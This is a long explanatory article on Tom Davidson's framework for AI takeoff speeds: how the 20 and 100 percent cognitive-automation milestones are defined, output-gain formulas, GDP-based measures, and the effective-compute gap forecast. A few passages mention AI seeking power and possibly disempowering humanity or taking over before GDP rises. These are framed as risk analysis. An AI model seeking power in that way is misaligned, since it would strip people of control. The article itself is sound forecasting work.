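# 20 Percent and 100 Percent Economic Automation: How the Milestones Are Defined and Forecast

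## How the share of automated work is defined

The 20 percent and 100 percent milestones come from Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The first milestone is AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The second is AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson asked how many years would pass between the two and called the length of that interval the takeoff speed.

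The interval matters to Davidson because a short one leaves little time to react. Governments and companies would see fewer warning signs before AI became dangerous, and researchers would have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to work with. Measuring the interval requires a start and an end, and AI progress has no obvious ones. Benchmarks test particular systems on narrow sets of problems. Davidson wanted a quantity that covers all AI systems together and every kind of mental work, but he knew of none that people could observe directly.

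He uses the share of tasks to add up abilities that arrive unevenly. This measure also fits the models economists already use for automation, in which output depends on the fraction of tasks that machines perform. Epoch AI argues in *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* that forecasting when tasks become automatable helps to forecast how fast AI itself will develop, because the prospect of automating valuable work attracts investment into AI.

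### Cognitive tasks and their weights

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This definition covers nearly all office work and much manual work. In Davidson's example, a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the fault, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next. The definition excludes only the purely physical part of the job.

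The tasks are also meant to be small. Proofreading a document and giving medical advice are coarse examples, since each contains subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. Davidson counts tasks at the lowest level, where AI either can or cannot do each one, so nobody has to score a task as half done.

A plain count of tasks would make the answer depend on how finely someone had cut up each job, so Davidson weights them by pay. The formula appears in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long technical document behind his summary:

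weight of a task = (pay that all workers earn while doing the task) ÷ (all the pay that workers earn)

A worker's pay for a task is the time spent on it multiplied by the hourly wage. The share of work that AI can do is the sum of the weights of the tasks it can do.

A hypothetical economy of three full-time workers illustrates how the share of automated work is calculated. In this economy, AI can only keep medical records and write routine code.

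| Worker | Yearly pay | Time on tasks AI can do | Pay earned on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $80,000 | 25% (records) | $20,000 |
| Programmer | $120,000 | 50% (routine code) | $60,000 |
| Driver | $40,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $240,000 | 25% of all hours | $80,000 |

AI covers work that accounts for $80,000 of the $240,000 in total pay, or 33 percent. It covers 25 percent of the hours, assuming all three people work the same amount. The two percentages differ because the programmer's time costs three times as much as the driver's. AI cannot do the whole job of any of the three.

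The driver's pay stays in the total even though this AI can do none of his tasks, because watching the road and deciding when to brake are cognitive tasks. A strict share of *cognitive* tasks would exclude pay for purely physical work. If the nurse spent another quarter of her time lifting patients, that $20,000 would be left out of the total, and the answer would rise from 33 to 36 percent. Davidson does not make this correction when he turns percentages into dollars. He treats all pay as pay for cognitive work and concedes that this makes his figure a bit high.

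Pay here is a proxy for a task's importance to output. Under the stricter definition in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a task's weight is the percentage by which GDP, the total value of what an economy produces in a year, would rise if people did 1 percent more of that task. The two definitions agree if the economy allocates labor efficiently, because employers then pay about as much for an extra hour of any task as that hour adds to output. Work that nobody pays for, such as caring for one's own children, has no weight under the pay formula.

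### From performing a task to automating it

Whether AI "can" do a task depends on how much help it gets. A determined team might get a model to handle almost any paperwork by rebuilding an office around it. Davidson therefore counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that organizations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change the workflow so that AI can perform the task in practice, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority.

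In the example of the nurse's records, a model might write accurate notes from a recording of her rounds. AI can readily perform this task if the hospital could connect the model to its records system in six months and would save money by doing so, even if it has no plans to begin. If the connection would take three years, AI cannot readily perform the task, however good the notes are. Better AI can also pass the test by needing less preparation, for example by using the old records system as it is.

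AI can *readily automate* a task only if it can readily perform the task and there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost nothing if there were only enough hardware to run one copy. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has replaced them only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones. Automating one task can also increase the number of copies needed to automate others. Once AI handles the email, people spend more of their time on other work such as coding, so replacing the coders takes more copies than before.

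The same distinction separates the 100 percent milestone from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks. One running copy is enough for AGI, while the 100 percent milestone requires enough copies to take over all human cognitive work. In most of his simulations, this extra requirement changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because a world with enough computing power to train such an AI usually has enough to run a great many copies. The exception is when AGI takes little computing power to train and therefore arrives while hardware is still scarce.

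### Capability milestones and impact milestones

Both milestones concern what AI could do. Davidson's January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines "20%-AI" as AI that could readily automate 20 percent of tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for that. This makes it a capability milestone, as distinct from an impact milestone, which is reached when AI actually does the work.

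The gap between capability and deployment can be large. In the same post, Davidson guessed that AI capability would take about three years to go from 20 percent to 100 percent. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. New technologies usually take decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and organizations that expect to be replaced will try to block the change, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to machines even with good evidence that the machines are safe. Davidson was not confident that deployment would take longer than capability. Developers might hold back their systems while they improve them and then release very capable ones all at once, and the impact could then be sudden.

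Davidson trusts his capability forecasts more than his impact forecasts, mostly because forecasting impact requires a capability forecast plus further assumptions. He must estimate how much a shortage of physical equipment holds AI back, how much regulation delays it, and how much tedious work it takes to fit AI into existing firms. The right assumptions also vary by field. Regulation might keep AI out of consumer services without affecting software research, and a lack of equipment might slow new technology without preventing a military advantage. A capability forecast lets people judge each field separately.

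He also considered an impact measure, the time it takes yearly GDP growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 or 30 percent. Growth is easy to measure, but it can lag far behind AI's capabilities, so economic signs might appear only after dangerous capabilities exist.

Davidson defines the milestone by what AI could automate, though he thinks the speed of impact is probably the more important question. He also grants that his capability measures are "at some risk of involving made-up concepts derived from a growth model." His forecast will be harder to check than a forecast of 20 percent annual growth, which national statistics would record. No statistical office will record the date on which AI could have automated 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and informed people may disagree about that date by years.

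### Measurement, new tasks and cost

In principle, one could measure the share by listing the tasks each person actually performs, noting what the person earns on each, and judging whether AI could take the task over with less than a year of preparation. Davidson accepts that this would involve many arbitrary calls about what to include, but thinks it could still support rough conclusions. It is also hard to separate capability from other factors. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, argue that existing measures of how exposed jobs are to AI do not cleanly separate whether AI can perform a task, whether deploying it is physically feasible, and whether institutions permit it. Davidson's share depends mainly on whether AI can perform the task, and partly on physical feasibility because of the one-year condition. He treats regulation as affecting AI's impact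 rather than the share.

His own estimate of the starting position shows how easily the two get mixed. In 2023 he put the share that AI could readily automate below 1 percent, because valuations of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year while 1 percent of the world's cognitive work was worth about $500 billion. But market size reflects adoption. If firms are slow to take up a useful tool, this method will understate what the tool can do. (Researchers have since tried more direct methods, from rating tasks to testing AI on real work.)

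Davidson suggests that readers who think the share of automated work can't be measured treat the percentage as an arbitrary one-dimensional scale from today's AI to AGI. The simulation still works on this reading, but the 20 percent mark loses its meaning in dollars, which is most of what makes it interesting.

Fixing the weights at 2020 creates another weakness, though there is a good reason to do it. Suppose that AI takes over the records and the routine code in the three-worker economy. The nurse spends the hours she gains on her patients, and the programmer spends his checking the AI's output, a task that did not exist before. Nobody is now paid to keep records or write routine code, so weights from the new payroll would put AI's share of the work at zero, even though AI is doing the same work that the first calculation credited it with. Base-year weights keep the share at 33 percent.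 Less extreme shifts of this kind are common. As machines made food production cheaper, its weight in the economy fell, while work that was harder to automate, as in health care and education, gained weight.

The drawback of a fixed basket is that it leaves out new tasks. The programmer's checking has no weight in the base year, so AI could reach 100 percent of the old basket while people still earned a living from work invented since. Davidson suggests that machines may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. A basket from 1700 would therefore show a very high automated share today, even though many people still work.

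Davidson concedes that the objection has some force. He replies that an apparently new task is often an old, unautomated one in a new application. For example, he sees checking an AI's code as the same careful reading that programmers did in 2020, which has since become more valuable. His simulation already makes unautomated tasks more important as automation proceeds, and anyone who expects many new tasks can strengthen that effect. He adds that the requirements for AGI should include any new tasks that appear. The reply works for the simulation's output, but it raises the bar for full automation, because an AI that must also master later tasks has to do more than 100 percent of the 2020 basket. Davidson says that the objection makes him see the percentage as less useful and meaningful.

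A task counts as one AI can "readily" perform only if adapting the workflow pays off, but the definition otherwise leaves out the cost of running the AI. Davidson defends this because he expects AI to cost less than human workers by the time it can do a task. When he wrote, an A100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 100 trillion calculations a second. A standard median estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so ten chips would match a brain for about $10 an hour, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

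The calculation assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a brain does. The Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of AI progress, starts from a much higher figure for AGI, 100 quadrillion calculations a second using 2020 algorithms. At the same rental price, that would cost $1,000 an hour, so the defense depends heavily on hardware and algorithms improving before AGI arrives. Davidson also cautions that heavy demand for chips could push their price back up. He adds that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run, and in that case he thinks the date to track is when automation becomes profitable.

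Later evidence on this point is divided. It builds on work by METR, an organization that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objected that METR's trends omit the cost of the work, and saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found no increase in the ratio of AI cost to human cost on the same task, measured at the task length where each successive model succeeds half the time. Even when it capped AI spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that AI could handle doubled about every three months. This favors Davidson's assumption, at least for software engineering, the kind of work that Ord uses to describe the METR trend, but it is weaker evidence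 about the nurse's records.

Davidson also concedes that the AI capability a task requires can depend on which other tasks AI already does. For example, once AI keeps a hospital ward's records in a standard form, it may need less ability to draw up the staff schedule from them. His model leaves this out and assigns each task a fixed level of required capability. He thinks correcting this would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs somewhat less likely, and that the effect is small compared with his other uncertainties.

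### Why tasks are not jobs

Popular summaries of Davidson's work have wrongly described the starting point as AI that can do 20 percent of *jobs*, which is a much more demanding standard. In the three-worker economy, AI does 33 percent of the work by value but none of the jobs, because to do even one it would need to master the hardest task in that job.

The same task share can also have very different effects on employment. If ten equally paid workers each spend a fifth of the week on paperwork and AI can do the paperwork, the share is 20 percent and all ten still have work to do. If AI can instead do everything that two of them do and nothing that the others do, the share is still 20 percent, but two people have lost their occupation. A 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which Davidson cites in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy summary, suggests that the first case is closer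 to the truth for machine learning, because most occupations include some tasks that it could automate but few are automatable in full.

The two readings may be closer than this arithmetic suggests, because tasks within a job are hard to separate. The nurse's notes draw on what she noticed at the bedside, and the hospital has arranged its work around one person who knows both. Firms do reorganize to split such tasks, but Davidson notes that this typically takes decades, while the definition of "readily" allows only one year. A task that looks separable may therefore fail the test until AI can do most of the rest of the job. Davidson expects this to bring the 20 percent and 100 percent milestones closer in difficulty, but not to make them equally difficult.

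AI could do 100 percent of cognitive tasks and still be unable to do 100 percent of jobs. It could find a plumbing fault, choose the repair and direct every movement, but a person or a machine would still have to do the physical work. To do 100 percent of jobs, AI would have to replace the plumber entirely.

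## Why 20 percent and 100 percent, and what each would do to output

Davidson wanted the interval to start when AI could have a massive economic effect and end when it could transform the economy completely. He calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary." He rejected 5 percent because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and 50 percent because AI might already be transforming the world by then, so the measurement would begin too late. These reasons would support 15 or 30 percent about as well as 20.

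The 100 percent milestone is easier to justify, because at that point AI could replace everything that human minds contribute to economic output, and Davidson thinks it could very likely disempower humanity permanently. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he guesses that AI would need to perform more than 70 percent of cognitive tasks before it could pose such a threat by seeking power, because mastering a field such as hacking or business strategy takes many abilities that are also useful elsewhere. He grants that his analysis of automation matters much less to people who expect the danger to come from a system that excels at a few tasks but cannot do most others.

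Other writers have defined takeoff as a later period. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it is the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which begins roughly where Davidson's interval ends. Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about the earlier period, when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact. He expects the later period to last less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down.

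### The value of 20 percent

World GDP was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to workers. If AI does 20 percent of that $50 trillion of work, it adds about $10 trillion a year. This assumes that firms use AI wherever they could profitably adapt to it within a year. The figure is slightly inflated because it counts pay for physical work. But AI costs less than the people it replaces, so it will probably do more of each task than they did, which would make the true value higher.

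The same multiplication would value 100 percent automation at $50 trillion, but it is a poor guide when the automated share is large. It counts only what people used to earn on the automated tasks, leaving out what those people produce after they move to other work and the effect of AI doing far more of a task than people ever did. To include these effects, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs.

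### How tasks combine into output

In a task-based production function, output depends on how much work goes into each of many tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If it is infinite, a hospital could make up for missing bedside care by keeping more records. If it is zero, the scarcest task alone determines output. Below 1, extra work on one task raises output only up to a ceiling set by the others. A task that limits output in this way is called a bottleneck.

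Davidson uses the form that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With tasks of equal weight, it is:

output = (average over all tasks of [work on the task]^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which gives an elasticity of two-thirds. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and starts with one unit of work on each. Multiplying the work on the first task by 100 multiplies output by only 3.3. If work on the second task stays the same, no amount of work on the first can multiply output by more than 4.

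Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions are a standard tool. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three at the core of Davidson's simulation, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The economists Jones and Tonetti also build their growth model on complementary tasks, and treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task.

The evidence for any particular elasticity is indirect. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, and Davidson's two-thirds lies near the middle. But that range describes how well machines have substituted for workers in general, not how well one mental task can substitute for another. Davidson calls the evidence he considered only weakly relevant.

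### The gain from automating part of the work

To find the smallest gain, suppose that people spread their work evenly over all tasks and that AI then automates a share x of them. The people who did those tasks move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. AI must at least match that level on its own tasks, or employers would still have reason to keep people on them. The work on every task has then grown by the same factor, and so has output:

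minimum gain = 1/(1 − x)

The largest gain comes from running an unlimited number of AI copies. The automated tasks then stop limiting output, which depends only on the share 1 − x that people still do. This multiplies output by a further (1 − x)^(1/ρ), which is 1/(1 − x)² when ρ is −0.5. Together the two steps give:

maximum gain = 1/(1 − x)³

| Share of tasks automated | Output at least | Output at most |
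|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Davidson works out the first three rows, and the fourth applies the same formulas. The right-hand column depends heavily on the elasticity. Across the range of elasticities that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the maximum at 50 percent automation runs from about 3.5 times to more than 200 times. At 20 percent it runs from 1.5 times to more than 5 times, so the start of Davidson's interval is less sensitive to the elasticity.

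The maximum also requires a lot of hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never contributes more than nine times the human input, output can rise at most tenfold, even if every task is automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

### Why the last few percent matter most

Each time AI automates half of the tasks that people still do, the minimum gain doubles and the maximum grows eightfold. Going from 0 to 50 percent therefore raises output by the same factor as going from 50 to 75 percent, or from 75 to 87.5 percent. As fewer human tasks remain, the whole workforce concentrates on them, so each newly automated task frees more people for each of the others. At 100 percent, both formulas divide by zero. No human task limits output any more, so it rises in proportion to the number of AI copies.

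Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual to cause explosive growth. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of the tasks of 2020 every year. With Davidson's exponent, automating the first 1 percent would raise maximum output by 3 percent, while going from 90 to 91 percent would raise it by 37 percent. Automating tasks at a steady rate would therefore produce slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end.

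Their argument depends on AI eventually automating the last tasks. They consider a case in which AI is too unreliable to work without human oversight, so people still do a quarter of tasks. If the elasticity is also as low as one-third, the maximum gain at 75 percent automation falls from 64-fold to 8-fold. They think it quite plausible that this combination would prevent explosive growth, though they regard both numbers as unfavorable choices.

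The CES function also treats every task as essential, but real firms can sometimes drop a task or redesign a product to avoid it. If customers would hardly miss the last tasks left to humans, those tasks could stop limiting output before AI can do them. The formulas would then overstate the importance of the last few percent.

Full automation also affects workers differently from partial automation. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec 2021) models a task with two complementary parts. People and machines can substitute for each other within a part, but neither part can replace the other. If machines can do only the first part, better machines make the human part scarcer and more valuable. Wages rise, and the workers' share of income approaches 100 percent. But growth eventually stops unless the number of workers or their productivity increases. If machines can do both parts, the workers'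 share falls toward zero and growth continues without them.

Growiec illustrates the difference between partial and full automation with photography. Kodak automated parts of its business for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram, which let people share pictures with no human work in between, had a team of fifteen when it started in 2010 and sold for over $1 billion two years later. The comparison overstates the gains from full automation, because Instagram depended on phones and networks that many people outside the company had built.

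In Growiec's model, the economy stagnates only if some essential task can never be fully automated. He argues that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who expect new tasks to keep creating work for people, assume that machines cannot do those tasks at first. If AI could do each new task as soon as it appeared, new tasks would not restore the demand for labor. What happens after the 100 percent milestone therefore depends heavily on whether the milestone covers only the tasks of 2020 or later ones too, a question that is awkward to answer under Davidson's fixed weights.

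### The limit from physical capital

The table shows gains for an economy that runs on mental work alone. Real production also needs machines, buildings and equipment, and mental work cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. *Hardware and software* (2024) divides inputs into "hardware", which is physical action by people or machines, and "software", which is the instructions for that action, from brains or computers. Production needs both, so even if AI did 100 percent of cognitive tasks and supplied unlimited software, the stock of hardware would still limit output.

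Davidson therefore reserves a fixed share of tasks for physical capital, which neither people nor AI can take over. He makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI without extra capital could raise GDP roughly sixfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the increase at roughly fourfold. This lower figure matches the two-task example above: if capital accounts for half of production and ρ is −0.5, no amount of mental work can raise output more than fourfold.

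Putting that limit into the table lowers the maximum gains. Under the same assumptions, unlimited AI on 20 percent of cognitive tasks would multiply GDP by at most 1.4, rising to 2.2 at 50 percent of tasks and 3.2 at 75 percent. Most of the possible rise in GDP would then come before the last quarter of the tasks is automated, even though the last tasks still add most to cognitive output. How much the final few percent matter for GDP therefore depends on how quickly the capital stock can grow.

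The limit also brings the table's lowest estimate closer to Davidson's $10 trillion. A minimum gain of 1.25 times would add $25 trillion to a $100 trillion economy. If mental work accounts for only half of production, the same increase in mental work adds about 11 percent, or $11 trillion.

Unlike the number of human workers, the stock of capital can grow quickly through investment. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason for slow investment to prevent explosive growth if the world can expand its capital by 30 percent a year. China's economy sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, so the world's capital would have to grow twice as fast as China's economy did at its peak, with AI helping to build it. China is a weak precedent because it was catching up with technology that richer countries already had.

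They also considered energy and land as possible bottlenecks. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They used the history of growth to estimate a roughly 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold. They thought it substantially less likely that such a bottleneck would block explosive growth, though they found the detailed evidence ambiguous.

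### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

Growth might be a better yardstick, since the percentages are hard to observe. Davidson measures the time yearly growth would take to rise from 5 percent to 20 or 30 percent, though he concedes that these endpoints are also arbitrary. The starting point is well above the recent rate of about 3 percent. World growth last exceeded 5 percent in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. Recovery from a war or disaster would not count. At 20 percent, Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up with events.

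A simplified version of his model connects the two scales. Its only bottleneck is capital's fixed share of production, and it assumes firms use AI immediately. AI's contribution to yearly growth is then half the automated share times the growth rate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, AI adds 10 percentage points to growth when it does 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and 30 points when it does 60 percent. Growth would pass 5 percent well before the 20 percent milestone. Tighter bottlenecks or slow adoption would delay that growth.

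Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live through very rapid growth before the most extreme growth began. This test does not require choosing two growth rates.

Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a takeoff fast if a ratio reaches 4 and slow if the ratios stay at 2 or below. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that every ratio would be about 2. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, but he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent.

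Using historical data from the researcher David Roodman, Davidson found ratios between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 for every doubling since. The research group AI Impacts found that a ratio above 4 was plausible around the agricultural revolution. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore be rare but perhaps not unprecedented. Davidson finds the ratios less arbitrary than a start and end date, but harder to think about.

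### Measuring AI's effect on cognitive output

Another of Davidson's measures is how many remote human workers without any AI developed after 2020 would be needed to match what people and AI now produce together. It uses neither GDP nor the list of tasks. If 1,000 people with AI do the mental work of 2,000 people without it, the multiplier is 2. Takeoff speed is then the time the multiplier takes to rise from 2 to 10.

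This measure doesn't require dividing the credit between people and AI, a division that makes little sense when each makes the other more productive. It also isn't limited by physical capital, since it counts only mental work. But nobody can observe what people would have produced without AI, so the multiplier is at least as hard to check as the task share.

Multipliers of 2 and 10 also mark a different part of the transition than 20 and 100 percent automation. Under the minimum-gain formula, the multiplier reaches 2 when AI does 50 percent of tasks and 10 when it does 90 percent. With unlimited AI copies, it reaches those levels at about 21 and 54 percent. A forecast of the time from a multiplier of 2 to one of 10 can therefore leave out the final tasks, so it should not replace a forecast of the time from 20 to 100 percent.

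### The objection to GDP

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that AI might take over before GDP accelerates. In that case, Christiano's test would show nothing unusual until it was too late to act. Kokotajlo makes the same objection to a common definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

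Regulation could also limit growth even if AI is very capable. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very powerful AI tools without becoming much richer, and someone watching only GDP would underestimate what AI can do.

Davidson still values GDP because it tends to rise with military power, technological progress and the world's total capacity to produce. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow unless advanced AI or one of a few other possible breakthroughs arrives, so a sharp acceleration with no other obvious cause would be good evidence of AI's impact.

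Measurement error is also unlikely to hide a large acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu note that early GDP estimates in rich countries show little systematic bias compared with later revisions. Official figures miss much of the value of free online services, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent.

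These points support using GDP to measure what AI has already done to the economy, but they don't address Kokotajlo's objection, which is about what AI could do before the economy changes. Davidson largely accepts that objection. He thinks that, because adoption takes time, AI might become able to kill everyone before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

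## The Full Takeoff Model: forecasting the milestones from computing power

Davidson forecasts the two milestones by estimating how much computing power developers would need to train AI for each one, then using the Full Takeoff Model to simulate how quickly they could get it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a public website where anyone can change the model's inputs and run it again. The original forecast dates from 2023, and newer data have made some of its inputs outdated.

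### Effective compute and the gap between the milestones

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms get more out of the same number of steps, so Davidson combines computing power and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. For a single training run, it is:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

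He sets the quality of 2020 algorithms at 1. If developers in 2025 can get the same result with a tenth of the FLOP, their algorithms have a quality of 10, and each FLOP they run counts as ten effective FLOP.

Davidson's central assumption is that AI able to readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 effective FLOP to train, and AI able to perform all of them would take 10^36. The ratio between the two, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000. The largest training run he knew of, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By his estimate, developers therefore needed about 30 million times as much effective compute to reach the 20 percent level.

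The figure of 10^36 is based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train AI that transforms the economy. Her median estimate was 10^35, which Davidson multiplies by ten in the *Takeoff speeds report* because AGI is a harder target.

Both figures depend on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. In the model, better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Anyone who thinks AGI requires a fundamentally new idea will disagree with this assumption, whatever numbers the model uses.

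### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

Davidson uses a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI's abilities are water rising over a landscape of human skills. The area of each region represents the economic value of the work, and its height represents how hard the work is for AI. The effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20 percent of the land to covering all of it.

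Nobody has measured this directly, so the *Takeoff speeds report* combines several kinds of indirect evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between kinds of task | About 5, at least 3 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5, at least 4 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
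| Animal brain size | About 3 | 2 |
| Length of tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Davidson also sets an upper limit on the gap. If AGI takes 10^36 effective FLOP and existing systems had used 3 × 10^24, the gap can't exceed about 11.5 orders of magnitude. He judged that even a system trained with 300 times more computation than PaLM could not readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, which lowers the limit to 9.

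Davidson estimated that OpenAI used about 300 times as much effective compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2. After using both models, he guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them. That would take 90,000 times as much effective compute, or about five orders of magnitude. More efficient training methods would reduce this to four, but he raised it back to five because the economy also includes non-language tasks.

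Davidson also used an extrapolation by the researcher Lukas Finnveden of how larger GPT models would score on a set of benchmarks. In that extrapolation, the first benchmark to pass 90 percent did so four to five orders of magnitude before the last. Davidson lowered this to three to account for better training methods and for one benchmark that closely resembled GPT's own training. He then added two because paid work is more varied than a set of tests that researchers had chosen to challenge the language models of the time.

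Training by trial and error could widen the gap further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's, AI could automate them much later than jobs that only require training like GPT's.

Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times larger, the result of about 24 successive 10 percent increases, would therefore add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He assumes that an AI model would gain as much from being ten times larger. Training it would take about 100 times the computation, because a larger model needs more examples and more computation for each one. This gives a gap of two orders of magnitude.

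Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives one or two, and comparing them with rats gives four to six, if one believes that selective breeding could have produced rats able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

All these comparisons probably make the gap look too small, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than a brain's. Davidson points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

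Cotra's report defines horizon length as roughly how much experience a system must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This may be a few seconds' worth for a system that completes sentences, but might be months for one that runs a project. If ten-second training is enough for 20 percent of tasks but AGI needs one-month training, that difference alone creates a gap of more than five orders of magnitude in training compute. Davidson gives this little weight, because researchers dispute whether horizon length is a useful concept and he doesn't know whether the two kinds of AI would differ in it.

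**Automating part of a job.** The difficulty of automating only part of a job narrows the gap. Suppose there are 100 small tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and fitting AI into a job is practical only once it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then change almost no jobs until it could do most of the 100 tasks, and soon afterwards it could do entire jobs. The 20 percent level would be almost as hard to reach as the 100 percent level.

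Davidson's estimate of a gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting evidence, and he would not be surprised by one or eight. He would guess two or three if AGI took only 10^30 effective FLOP, and five or six if it took 10^38 or more.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer invited by Davidson objected to how he combined the evidence. The reviewer argued that the brain comparisons do not account for AI's uneven abilities, so they give only a minimum size for the gap. If one comparison gives a minimum of two orders of magnitude and another gives five, the gap is at least five, and averaging them makes no sense. The reviewer also saw little value in measuring progress within one field, since AI has already passed the best humans in some fields without reaching useful ability in others. This criticism is persuasive because the gap is meant to describe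 differences between tasks, and the direct evidence on those differences suggests five orders of magnitude or more. The main reason to keep the estimate at four is the difficulty of automating part of a job.

### From the gap to a number of years

The simplest way to forecast is to divide the gap by the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson expects fast growth once governments and large companies recognize what AI could be worth, a moment he calls "wake up." He estimates the growth rate from four trends.

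| What grows | Estimated growth after "wake up" |
|---|---|
| World supply of AI chips | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of those chips used in the largest training run | Triples every year until it reaches a limit |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Quality of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years |

For the supply of chips, Davidson looked at the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War. For hardware and algorithms, he used past returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research led to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research led to 1.25 doublings in the quality of algorithms.

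Together, these trends increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. The rate falls to about 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Over the whole interval the average is about 0.5, roughly a tripling every year:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 a year = 8 years

With the slower growth in Cotra's report, the same gap would take 11 to 15 years to cross.

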